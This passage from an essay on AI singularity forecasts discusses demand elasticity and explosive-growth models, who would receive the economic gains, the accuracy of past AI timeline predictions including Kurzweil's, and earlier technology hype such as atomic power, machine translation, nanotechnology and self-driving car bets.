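In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (September 2005), Quiggin asked a similar question about what would happen to spending on computing as it got cheaper. Moore's law implied a thousandfold improvement in twenty years. He saw two possibilities. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things, very fast and at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing.

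The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 32 times as much computing but spend only a thirty-second as much on it, so it becomes a trivial part of the economy. At 1.5, they buy about 32,000 times as much and spend 32 times as much. Computing's share of the economy stays constant, and growth continues at the usual 3 per cent or so, only if the elasticity is almost exactly 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because it would be odd for an economy to stay balanced on a single value.

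His example of the second possibility is communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and then by 70 per cent a year from about 1990. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant". By coincidence, *AI 2040* also forecasts annual growth of 70 per cent for the world in the 2030s. Quiggin didn't think the singularity was near but, unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he would not rule out such growth. In 2005 he judged that the elasticity was a little above 1.

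A commenter on his blog objected that the elasticity is a symptom and not a cause, because whether demand for computers proves elastic depends on whether they turn out to be able to do almost everything. That is right, and it means nobody can use the elasticity to predict whether computers will get that far, though people can measure it along the way.

Quiggin republished the argument in October 2026, as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas. When he posted it again on 29 November, he asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case investors would lose most of their money, but he said nobody can tell for sure. AI companies' revenue grew very fast during 2026 while the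 price of a given level of ability fell, so demand has been elastic so far. But demand for almost any successful new product is elastic at first, when hardly anyone has it. The test is whether demand stays elastic once AI takes a large share of people's spending.

### Machines that build machines

People who expect explosive growth accept that a scarce input can hold back output, but they deny that B will stay scarce. Once AI and robots can do everything workers do, they argue, factories can produce labour.

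Tom Davidson made this case in 2021 in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. He argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when birth rates fell, but AI workers could restore it, because investors would build as many as they could pay for.

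Davidson assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including physical work and research, and that owners reinvest much of the proceeds. He took seriously the objections that growth has not accelerated for over a century, that a few essential human tasks could hold back the whole economy, and that ideas may get harder to find too quickly for growth to accelerate. Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and also concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. They were not confident, because governments might restrict AI heavily, automation might come slowly, superhuman abilities might be worth less than people imagine, and land, energy and machinery might accumulate too slowly. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, which is a much weaker claim than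 a forecast of a singularity by 2042.

Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic models, find that automating production with robots matters more for economic growth than automating research. Machines that can make more machines raise growth dramatically on their own, while machines that only do research may not. This is almost the reverse of the emphasis in the debate about an intelligence explosion, which focuses on automating research.

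A simple calculation shows what the robots would have to achieve. If machines do all the work, the stock of machines grows at a rate of

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machinery − wear

A dollar of capital now supports roughly 33 cents of output a year. If owners reinvested half of that output and 5 per cent of the capital wore out each year, the economy would grow by about 12 per cent a year, six times the historical rate, even without new inventions. For the economy to grow by 80 per cent a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.70 a year, enough to earn back its cost in about seven months.

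Some enthusiasts think robots could do much better. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make and works almost around the clock at $30 an hour, the rate for a human worker. It would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* adds that the robot's AI would be cheap, because the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly every year.

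The weak point is the $30 figure, which is what an hour of labour is worth while labour is scarce. The argument is that labour will stop being scarce. If hundreds of millions of robots pushed the value of an hour's work down to $3, a $30,000 robot would take more than a year to pay for itself. At $100,000, which the same essay gives as a plausible manufacturing cost, it would take almost four years. Growth could still be very fast by historical standards, but the six-week figure applies only to the first robots. A follow-up calculation that starts from existing US factories suggests that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and half as long the second.

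The policy researcher Séb Krier objected to *AI 2040* along similar lines. He doubts that the economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032, and thinks the scenario moves far too quickly from AI that can do tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all workers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that he doesn't engage with the team's lengthy arguments for fast adoption and explosive growth. The complaint is fair, since his essay mostly states its economic objections without developing them, but it doesn't make dependable robots any more likely by the early 2030s.

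The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence can do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who don't. People in the first group would expect a superintelligent system to find a way round any scarce input, perhaps with a kind of factory nobody has thought of. Growth models can't settle whether it could, because they take the list of bottlenecks as given.

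Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits explosive growth, and show how to get it from an undergraduate textbook model. They object that it would require five conditions to hold together: automation spreads quickly through the entire economy; people keep spending heavily on whatever machines now make; someone can buy the output and firms invest to produce it; AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much; and AI also speeds up research. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. If the figure Krier disputes is correct, they would lose that bet in 2032.

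RAND, a US research institute, gives a more modest estimate. It simulated one world in which AI only assists people and another in which it replaces them completely and safely. Growth in the second averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher, which RAND calls an upper bound on the economic benefit. Over sixteen years, the extra growth would make people about 80 per cent richer than in the first world, a very large gain but still far from a singularity.

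### Who would receive the gains?

Output can grow while most people get none of the increase. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60 per cent to 45. As a percentage of GDP without AI, the total income of workers as a group is then 59 (0.45 × 1.32) instead of 60, so the owners of capital receive the entire increase. Wages outside cognitive jobs end up 34 per cent higher than they would have been, while wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 per cent lower and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

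The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect that if AI advances very rapidly, the richest tenth of Americans will own 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050, the highest share since 1939, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who later shared a Nobel prize, gathered the historical evidence for this worry in *Power and Progress* (2023). Better ploughs and mills in medieval Europe mostly enriched the Church and the nobility, who spent the surplus on cathedrals. The cotton gin made the American South rich by extending slavery. In Britain's early factories, people worked longer hours for wages that barely rose. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that technology raises ordinary incomes only when it creates new work for people and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

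The long-run record is much better. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) includes a passage by the economist Steven Landsburg, who says that people lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year for nearly all of history, until incomes began to rise about ten generations ago. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer notes that food fell from about half of an American household's budget in 1870 to about 15 per cent in 1970. Gains that large cannot have gone only to the rich.

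Both accounts are true, but of different periods. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and wages by 123 per cent. Wages made up most of the lost ground, but too late for someone who had started work in a mill in 1780. The period of slow wage growth lasted sixty years, almost four times as long as the sixteen years in the forecast.

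The catching-up may also depend on employers needing workers. Wages eventually rose because factories had to compete for workers, which employers would no longer have to do if machines could do all the work. Full automation, the assumption that removes the limit on output, would therefore also remove the main way people shared in earlier growth. Trammell and Korinek find that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

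In *AI 2040*, governments address this by selling permits for robots and paying every American a dividend, which reaches $45,000 a year in 2032 and, according to Krier, a million dollars in 2035. If the growth happened, the money would exist, but whether governments would distribute it is a separate forecast.

### Things machines cannot multiply

Some things people want would remain in fixed supply even if everyone shared in the growth. AI cannot add houses within walking distance of a particular beach, so when everyone gets richer, the price of those houses goes up and the same number of families live in them. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. Attention is limited too, since each person has about sixteen waking hours a day for friends, music or news, however much music or news machines produce. Moll and Imas add "relational" goods, which people value because a particular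 human provides them.

These limits are less strict than they seem. Better transport brings more land within reach, and new games and hobbies give people new ways to be admired. But as other things get cheaper, people will spend a larger share of their money on what remains scarce, which is another reason for GDP to grow more slowly than machine output.

GDP can also understate the benefits. When people read an encyclopedia free online instead of buying one, GDP no longer includes the purchase, even though they still have an encyclopedia to use. As St. Onge explains in *What AI Does to Jobs. And Paychecks*, Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture only about a fiftieth of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest goes to consumers. So life could become much better even if measured growth were modest.

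An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Surveys suggest that life satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles. The 200-fold growth in *AI 2040* is fewer than eight doublings, about the gap between an income of $500 a year and one of $100,000. That would be an immense improvement within ten years. But the next 200-fold increase would add only the same improvement again, and there is little evidence about how people would feel at such incomes.

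Health benefits have clearer limits. Rich countries have already prevented most child deaths, and by deBoer's figures, fewer than 6 of every 1,000 American babies now die before their first birthday. Treating the diseases of old age one at a time would also bring limited gains. Demographers have estimated that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else.

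Kurzweil would reply that he expects medicine to defeat ageing itself. If people kept the death rate of a ten-year-old, who is more likely to die in an accident than of any disease of age, they would live for thousands of years on average. As in the argument about labour, removing most of the limits one by one brings moderate gains, and removing the last brings far larger ones. The forecast therefore depends on whether anyone can remove that last limit by 2045.

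### Harms that grow with capability

Jones warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may speed up its dangers. A chain fails when one link breaks, so an attacker needs to be good at only one thing. His examples are a person using a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the two-input example, if A is 1,000 and an attack destroys half of B, output falls by about 2 per cent when the inputs substitute well and by half when they substitute badly. The larger loss cancels everything the thousandfold increase in A had achieved. An economy in which AI brings only moderate gains because its inputs substitute badly therefore also has the most to lose from a single successful attack.

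Harms may also arrive before benefits. A new drug takes years to reach patients, while a person can release a pathogen without waiting for approval. Kokotajlo told Semafor, for *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. For this reason, Plan A limits robots and computing power throughout the 2030s, giving up some growth even though it expects faster growth than almost any economist does.

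## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Readers can also judge a singularity forecast by checking how similar forecasts turned out. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed to show some patterns.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predictions were common, so many of the dates must be badly wrong.

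Forecasters especially favored dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 34 of the 95 predictions of human-level AI. Cynics say forecasters choose this range because it is close enough to make their work look important but too far off for anyone to check before they retire.

Another cynical theory is that forecasters choose a date near the end of their own lives, so that AI arrives just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions by estimating how long each forecaster could expect to live. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that death, about nine would have fallen that close, so the theory has little support. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 at one of his predicted dates, 2029, which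 fits the theory, and 97 at the other, 2045, which does not.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Research on expertise finds that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it. Nobody has had any practice at predicting when the first human-level machine will arrive. Forecasting is also harder if AI needs new ideas, which nobody can schedule, rather than only hard work, which managers can schedule fairly well. Their example of a problem that needs new ideas was the Riemann hypothesis, then about 150 years old. According to Williams, others have now independently verified the proof that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude's help, a route that would have been hard to include in an estimate in 2012. Forecasters who expect human-level AI as soon as computers match the brain's power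 assume that only hard work remains, often without defending that assumption.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. The time between making the prediction and the date predicted was similar for these and the others, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts have the same faults. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and excludes most long-range forecasts, however bad, since their dates had not yet passed.

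### A misread spreadsheet column

The paper also reported that experts and laypeople gave almost identical dates, which suggested that knowing about AI doesn't help anyone predict it. In June 2016, AI Impacts explained that this finding came from a mistake. The published spreadsheet has a column labelled "expert authority", which records how each forecaster arrived at a date, but it doesn't record who was an expert. Sixty-two predictions have that label, the same as the number of expert predictions in the paper. Sotala agreed that mistaking the label for expert status probably caused the error.

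The label seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. An expert who built a model would be in the other group. Kurzweil, Good and three other forecasters appear in both groups, so the study partly compared people with themselves.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

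| Group | Predicts AI in 10–25 years | Predicts AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from very few people, but they suggest the opposite of the original finding. AGI researchers chose a near date twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

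The correction doesn't affect the lifetime test or the disagreement among forecasters, and every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. It removes the evidence that experts know no more than laypeople, but it doesn't show that they know more, since a more optimistic group isn't necessarily more accurate.

The 95 predictions also represent fewer than 95 independent opinions. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

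### Is AI always twenty years away?

In October 2026, Quiggin compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is proverbially always twenty years away. Muehlhauser thought in 2015, judging by eye from a chart of predictions, that forecasters had postponed AI's arrival by roughly a year every year. One innocent explanation, he suggested, is that people with no idea when a technology will arrive avoid saying less than ten years, because nobody can see how to build it yet, and avoid saying more than fifty, because that sounds overconfident.

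Surveys of researchers don't fit the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In a survey published in 1973, almost all the computer scientists expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, and they were right. Grace (2015) found in *Update on all the AI predictions* that individual predictions made since 2000 had a median of 2042, then 27 years away. The AI Impacts survey of 2026 also gives 2042, now sixteen years away.

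AI Impacts' earlier surveys moved in the same direction. AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In ten years, the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 16, because the forecast date has also moved 19 years earlier. An estimate that moves that much in a decade isn't precise, and it could move again in either direction.

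### Who grades Kurzweil?

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in more detail than most futurists provide, enough for other people to grade its accuracy.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them correct or "essentially correct", meaning only a few years late. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions and 102 successes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong recruited them on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. Eighteen signed up and nine did the work, each going through the statements in a random order. A separate group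 from Youtopia, a volunteering site, gave lower ratings. For 2019, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, with the results in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Predictions for | Grader | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
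| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how generously each read his predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this as correct partly because people wore iPods clipped to their shirts. He also counted his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye, because a few existed and he had not said they would be common. The volunteers may have been too harsh in other cases, since some probably didn't know about the newest products.

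The science journalist John Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, objected that some of Kurzweil's clearest successes were not very original. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to libraries and databases around the world. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals, on which they could look up telephone numbers, chat with strangers and buy train tickets.

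Even if the grading is fair, a score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers rated these as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives a failed forecast about roads a score of 50 per cent. Armstrong still thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific.

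The volunteers were unanimous on only five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality, and they judged all five false. For example, he expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images convincing enough that a caller could seem to be in the room. He did better on software. One reader of Armstrong's results noted that good speech recognition and machine translation had arrived just in time for 2019, while computer chips made of carbon nanotubes showed no sign of arriving. The same reader thought Kurzweil's usual mistake was to overestimate how much hardware and biology would change. His forecast for the 2030s and 2040s relies heavily on advances in both.

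Some of these predictions may simply be early. If Kurzweil's dates are always ten years too soon, the singularity he forecast in 2005 for 2045 would come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it would come in 2085. Grading the 2019 list again in 2029 would help show which is closer, because most of its predictions should have come true by then if he was only ten years early.

### Turing, Vinge and the Kapor bet

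Most older forecasts gave dates that were too early. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool judges 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the twentieth century ended, but none was.

Vinge's thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in 2023, when no machine came close to surpassing humans at nearly all intellectual work. Read literally, his forecast is hard to disprove, because he promised only the "technological means", which might exist for years before anyone used them. His more cautious window, from 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

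Turing's prediction came true about a quarter of a century late. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study in which nearly 500 people took part in text conversations. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it what character to play, and 36 per cent of the time when they had not. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

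This doesn't settle Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, which requires a computer to pass a much harder test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, a computer and three people. At least two judges must mistake the computer for a person. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the three people. In the San Diego study, the longer conversations lasted 15 minutes. In September 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

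A win would be an impressive success for a forecast he has defended for more than two decades, but it would not mean that human-level AI had arrived in the sense he intended. The San Diego researchers think the Turing test now measures how humanlike a machine seems, because machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. GPT-4.5 did well partly by making mistakes as a person would.

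### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the best forecasters have badly underestimated progress in AI. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. A system reached that standard in July 2025.

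The superforecasters also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks, so their miss on the gold medal was not just bad luck. That miss alone would not prove that they were poor forecasters, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in every 43 cases. AI specialists in the same tournament gave the gold medal 8.6 per cent, which was better but still far too low. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but this assumption was wrong for AI capabilities.

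Daniel Kokotajlo was much more accurate. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Williams judges has proved surprisingly accurate. Kokotajlo expected language models to attract enormous investment and become popular as chatbots and assistants. He was too cautious in places. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system was already beating most human players in 2022.

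This success deserves credit, but somewhat less because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and people remember the most accurate scenario. Kokotajlo's next big scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could check it.

His organization, the AI Futures Project, has graded the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 and found that AI was advancing at about 65 to 75 per cent of the forecast pace. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after its publication in April 2025. At the slower pace, this would take 31 to 35 months and happen between November 2027 and March 2028. That is a small error for such an extreme forecast. The same shortfall would add five to nine years to a sixteen-year forecast.

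Like Kurzweil, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, but its assessment is easier to believe because it was unfavorable. The figure describes 2025, though, and METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October of that year.

Sceptics have also made correct forecasts. Muehlhauser confidently predicted in 2015 that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years. He meant a machine that could do 95 per cent of occupations as well as the typical worker, with at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. No system could do that by October 2025.

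Muehlhauser also cites a 2012 study by Mullins, the most thorough review of old technology forecasts he had seen. It suggests that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than expert judgement. This fits the Olympiad result and is a good reason to take trends such as METR's time horizon seriously. But the method works only for things that have been measured, and there is no long series of measurements for the transformation of human life.

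### What current forecasts predict

The newest forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, but they don't all predict the same event. Kokotajlo revised his forecast to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic. The Metaculus dates in the table come from the site's July 2026 question list, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) dates come from its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

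| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test and a school mathematics exam | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder list, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
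| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| FRI superforecasters | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The condition in the last two rows makes their dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. FRI's panel gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and its median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The panel therefore gives about a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050, and its unconditional median would be later.

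Definitions account for some of the spread. On Metaculus, the dates from two questions, answered by about 1,800 and 1,900 people, differ by four years because one sets a harder list of tests. In September 2025 its forecasters also gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which requires a machine to match three graduate students in an interview with experts. The AI researchers give even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but their definition requires machines that could replace every worker.

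The wording of a question can affect a forecast even more than the event being forecast. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about every *occupation* becoming fully automatable, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents have no settled date in mind and come up with one when asked.

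Muehlhauser similarly noticed in conversation that when he seemed to change people's minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how to extrapolate past progress, their forecast date rarely changed. He suspected that their arguments had never determined the date, and wondered whether the same was true of his own forecasts.

Differences in definition explain at most part of the spread. AI Impacts' standard includes physical work and FRI's doesn't, so AI Impacts' standard should take longer to meet. Yet the AI researchers it surveyed gave a date eight years earlier than FRI's experts did. The two surveys asked different people, and AI Impacts asks its respondents to assume that no major disruption stops scientific work. Some of the gap is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will progress. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates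 progress, which is a reason to expect its 2050 date to move earlier.

### Does accuracy about AI carry over to daily life?

Forecasters have sometimes been right about AI but wrong about society and the economy. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got much of the technology right, but it also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories by the mid-2020s. This has happened much less than he expected. Kurzweil correctly predicted better translation software, but in the same book he predicted uninterrupted growth for the US economy and stock market until 2019. Within ten years of the book's publication, the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

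Forecasts unrelated to the singularity show the same split. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. When Richard Albright had experts grade the list in 2002, they judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright thought computing was easier to predict because its trends were steady. Medicine, transport and housing, which make up much of daily life, have no trend as steady as Moore's law.

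People who predict benchmark scores find out within months whether they were right and can correct their methods, but people who predict a transformed society in 2042 get no such feedback unless they also predict what should happen before then. The bet by Moll and Imas on US growth through 2033 is a rare economic forecast whose result both sides will know well before 2042.

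## Do these forecasts resemble past technology hype?

The forecasts graded so far were mostly about AI and computing, but critics also compare singularity forecasts with past promises about other technologies. They argue that most of those promises, often made by people who knew the field well, failed or came true decades late. The critics conclude that singularity forecasts deserve strong skepticism too, because nobody has shown that they are different.

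A poor record among similar promises makes a particular one less likely to be true, but can't show that it is false. How much less likely depends on which promises count as similar.

### Four earlier promises

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that the next generation would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives as people learned what causes ageing. Kurzweil and Altman now make similar promises. Strauss's evidence also resembled theirs. He listed what atomic science had achieved in only 15 years.

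Strauss probably meant fission, the process used in ordinary reactors, although the nuclear industry's defenders later said he meant fusion, which was still a secret research programme. Thomas Wellock, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the defenders' claim. The staff notes for the speech dealt with reactors. When reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles" a few days later, Strauss repeated the phrase and said the day might be "close at hand". Once he could talk about fusion, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. He may not have meant that electricity would be free. He compared it to water, which many American cities supplied for a flat fee.

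Reactors now supply about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and customers are still billed for how much they use. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, came seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Soon after the speech, the president of an Ohio power company had pointed out that fuel makes up only a small part of an electricity bill, so even very cheap fuel leaves the cost of power stations and wires.

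The Atlantic Council (2018) argued that much of the rest of Strauss's forecast had come true, because people travelled faster and farther, health had improved and the old kind of famine had ended. That assessment is generous, since the century's worst famine began in China five years after the speech, airliners stopped getting faster at about the same time, and nuclear power contributed little to the gains in health.

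Early AI research also produced optimistic forecasts. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation might be achieved in three to five years. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. Most of the funding then stopped.

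In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research funders that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. British and American funders made deep cuts to AI research.

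Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could converse, translate and reason. Some expert systems saved their owners millions of dollars a year, but they were expensive to update and failed badly on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended well short of its goals. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the field kept lagging behind some futurists' predictions until 2017. That year, Google researchers published the network design behind today's language models. Good machine translation arrived soon afterwards, more than fifty years later than Dostert had hoped.

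The promise of molecular nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting atoms in place one by one. Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to help overcome poverty and disease in the 2020s, but nobody has built an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that an assembler's fingers would be too thick and too sticky for the job because they would also be made of atoms.

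The word "nanotechnology" came to cover almost any work with very small structures. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation expected the nanotechnology market to reach $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. One research firm's count for 2014 exceeded that figure, but it included the full value of finished goods that contained some nanomaterial. Nordmann said in 2008 that nanotechnology had not affected his life at all. It probably has since, because tiny fat particles carried the main ingredient of two Covid-19 vaccines into people's cells. Those particles have almost nothing in common with Drexler's machines, so they are poor evidence that his forecast was merely early.

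In November 2010 the writer Ryan Avent said his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee bet him $500 that they would not, and the bet ran for a little over fifteen years. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee 2010), a person without a driving licence had to be able to get into a car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be on general sale or for hire as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it, even remotely.

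Lee gave several reasons for doubt. Turning a prototype into a product takes longer than people expect. Cars must be far more reliable than phones, because a dropped call doesn't hurt anyone. Courts would make a manufacturer pay more for a crash than an ordinary driver would, and regulators would fear being blamed for a new kind of death. Lee thought sixteen years might be enough for either the engineering or the law, but that lawmakers would not start until the engineers had nearly finished.

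Lee won in March 2026, although he was partly wrong about the reasons. Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011 and California in 2012, long before the cars were ready, so engineering caused more of the delay than he expected. He was also too pessimistic in doubting that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020. In September 2026 it began gradually opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

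Waymo is growing fast but remains small. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. That is about 0.2 per cent of Uber's weekly average in 2025, when Uber provided about 13.5 billion trips. If Waymo's rides kept doubling every six or seven months, they would match Uber's 2025 total in about five years. But Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that growth in California was sluggish in the summer of 2026, before a record September, and that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger.

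Avent might have won with years to spare if the bet had specified a trip across Phoenix, though that depends on whether the advice Waymo's remote staff sometimes give its cars counted as guidance. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes a later bet with a much harder test, in which the programmer Jeff Atwood stakes $10,000 against John Carmack's prediction that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions will be available in major cities by January 2030.

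### Which past cases are similar?

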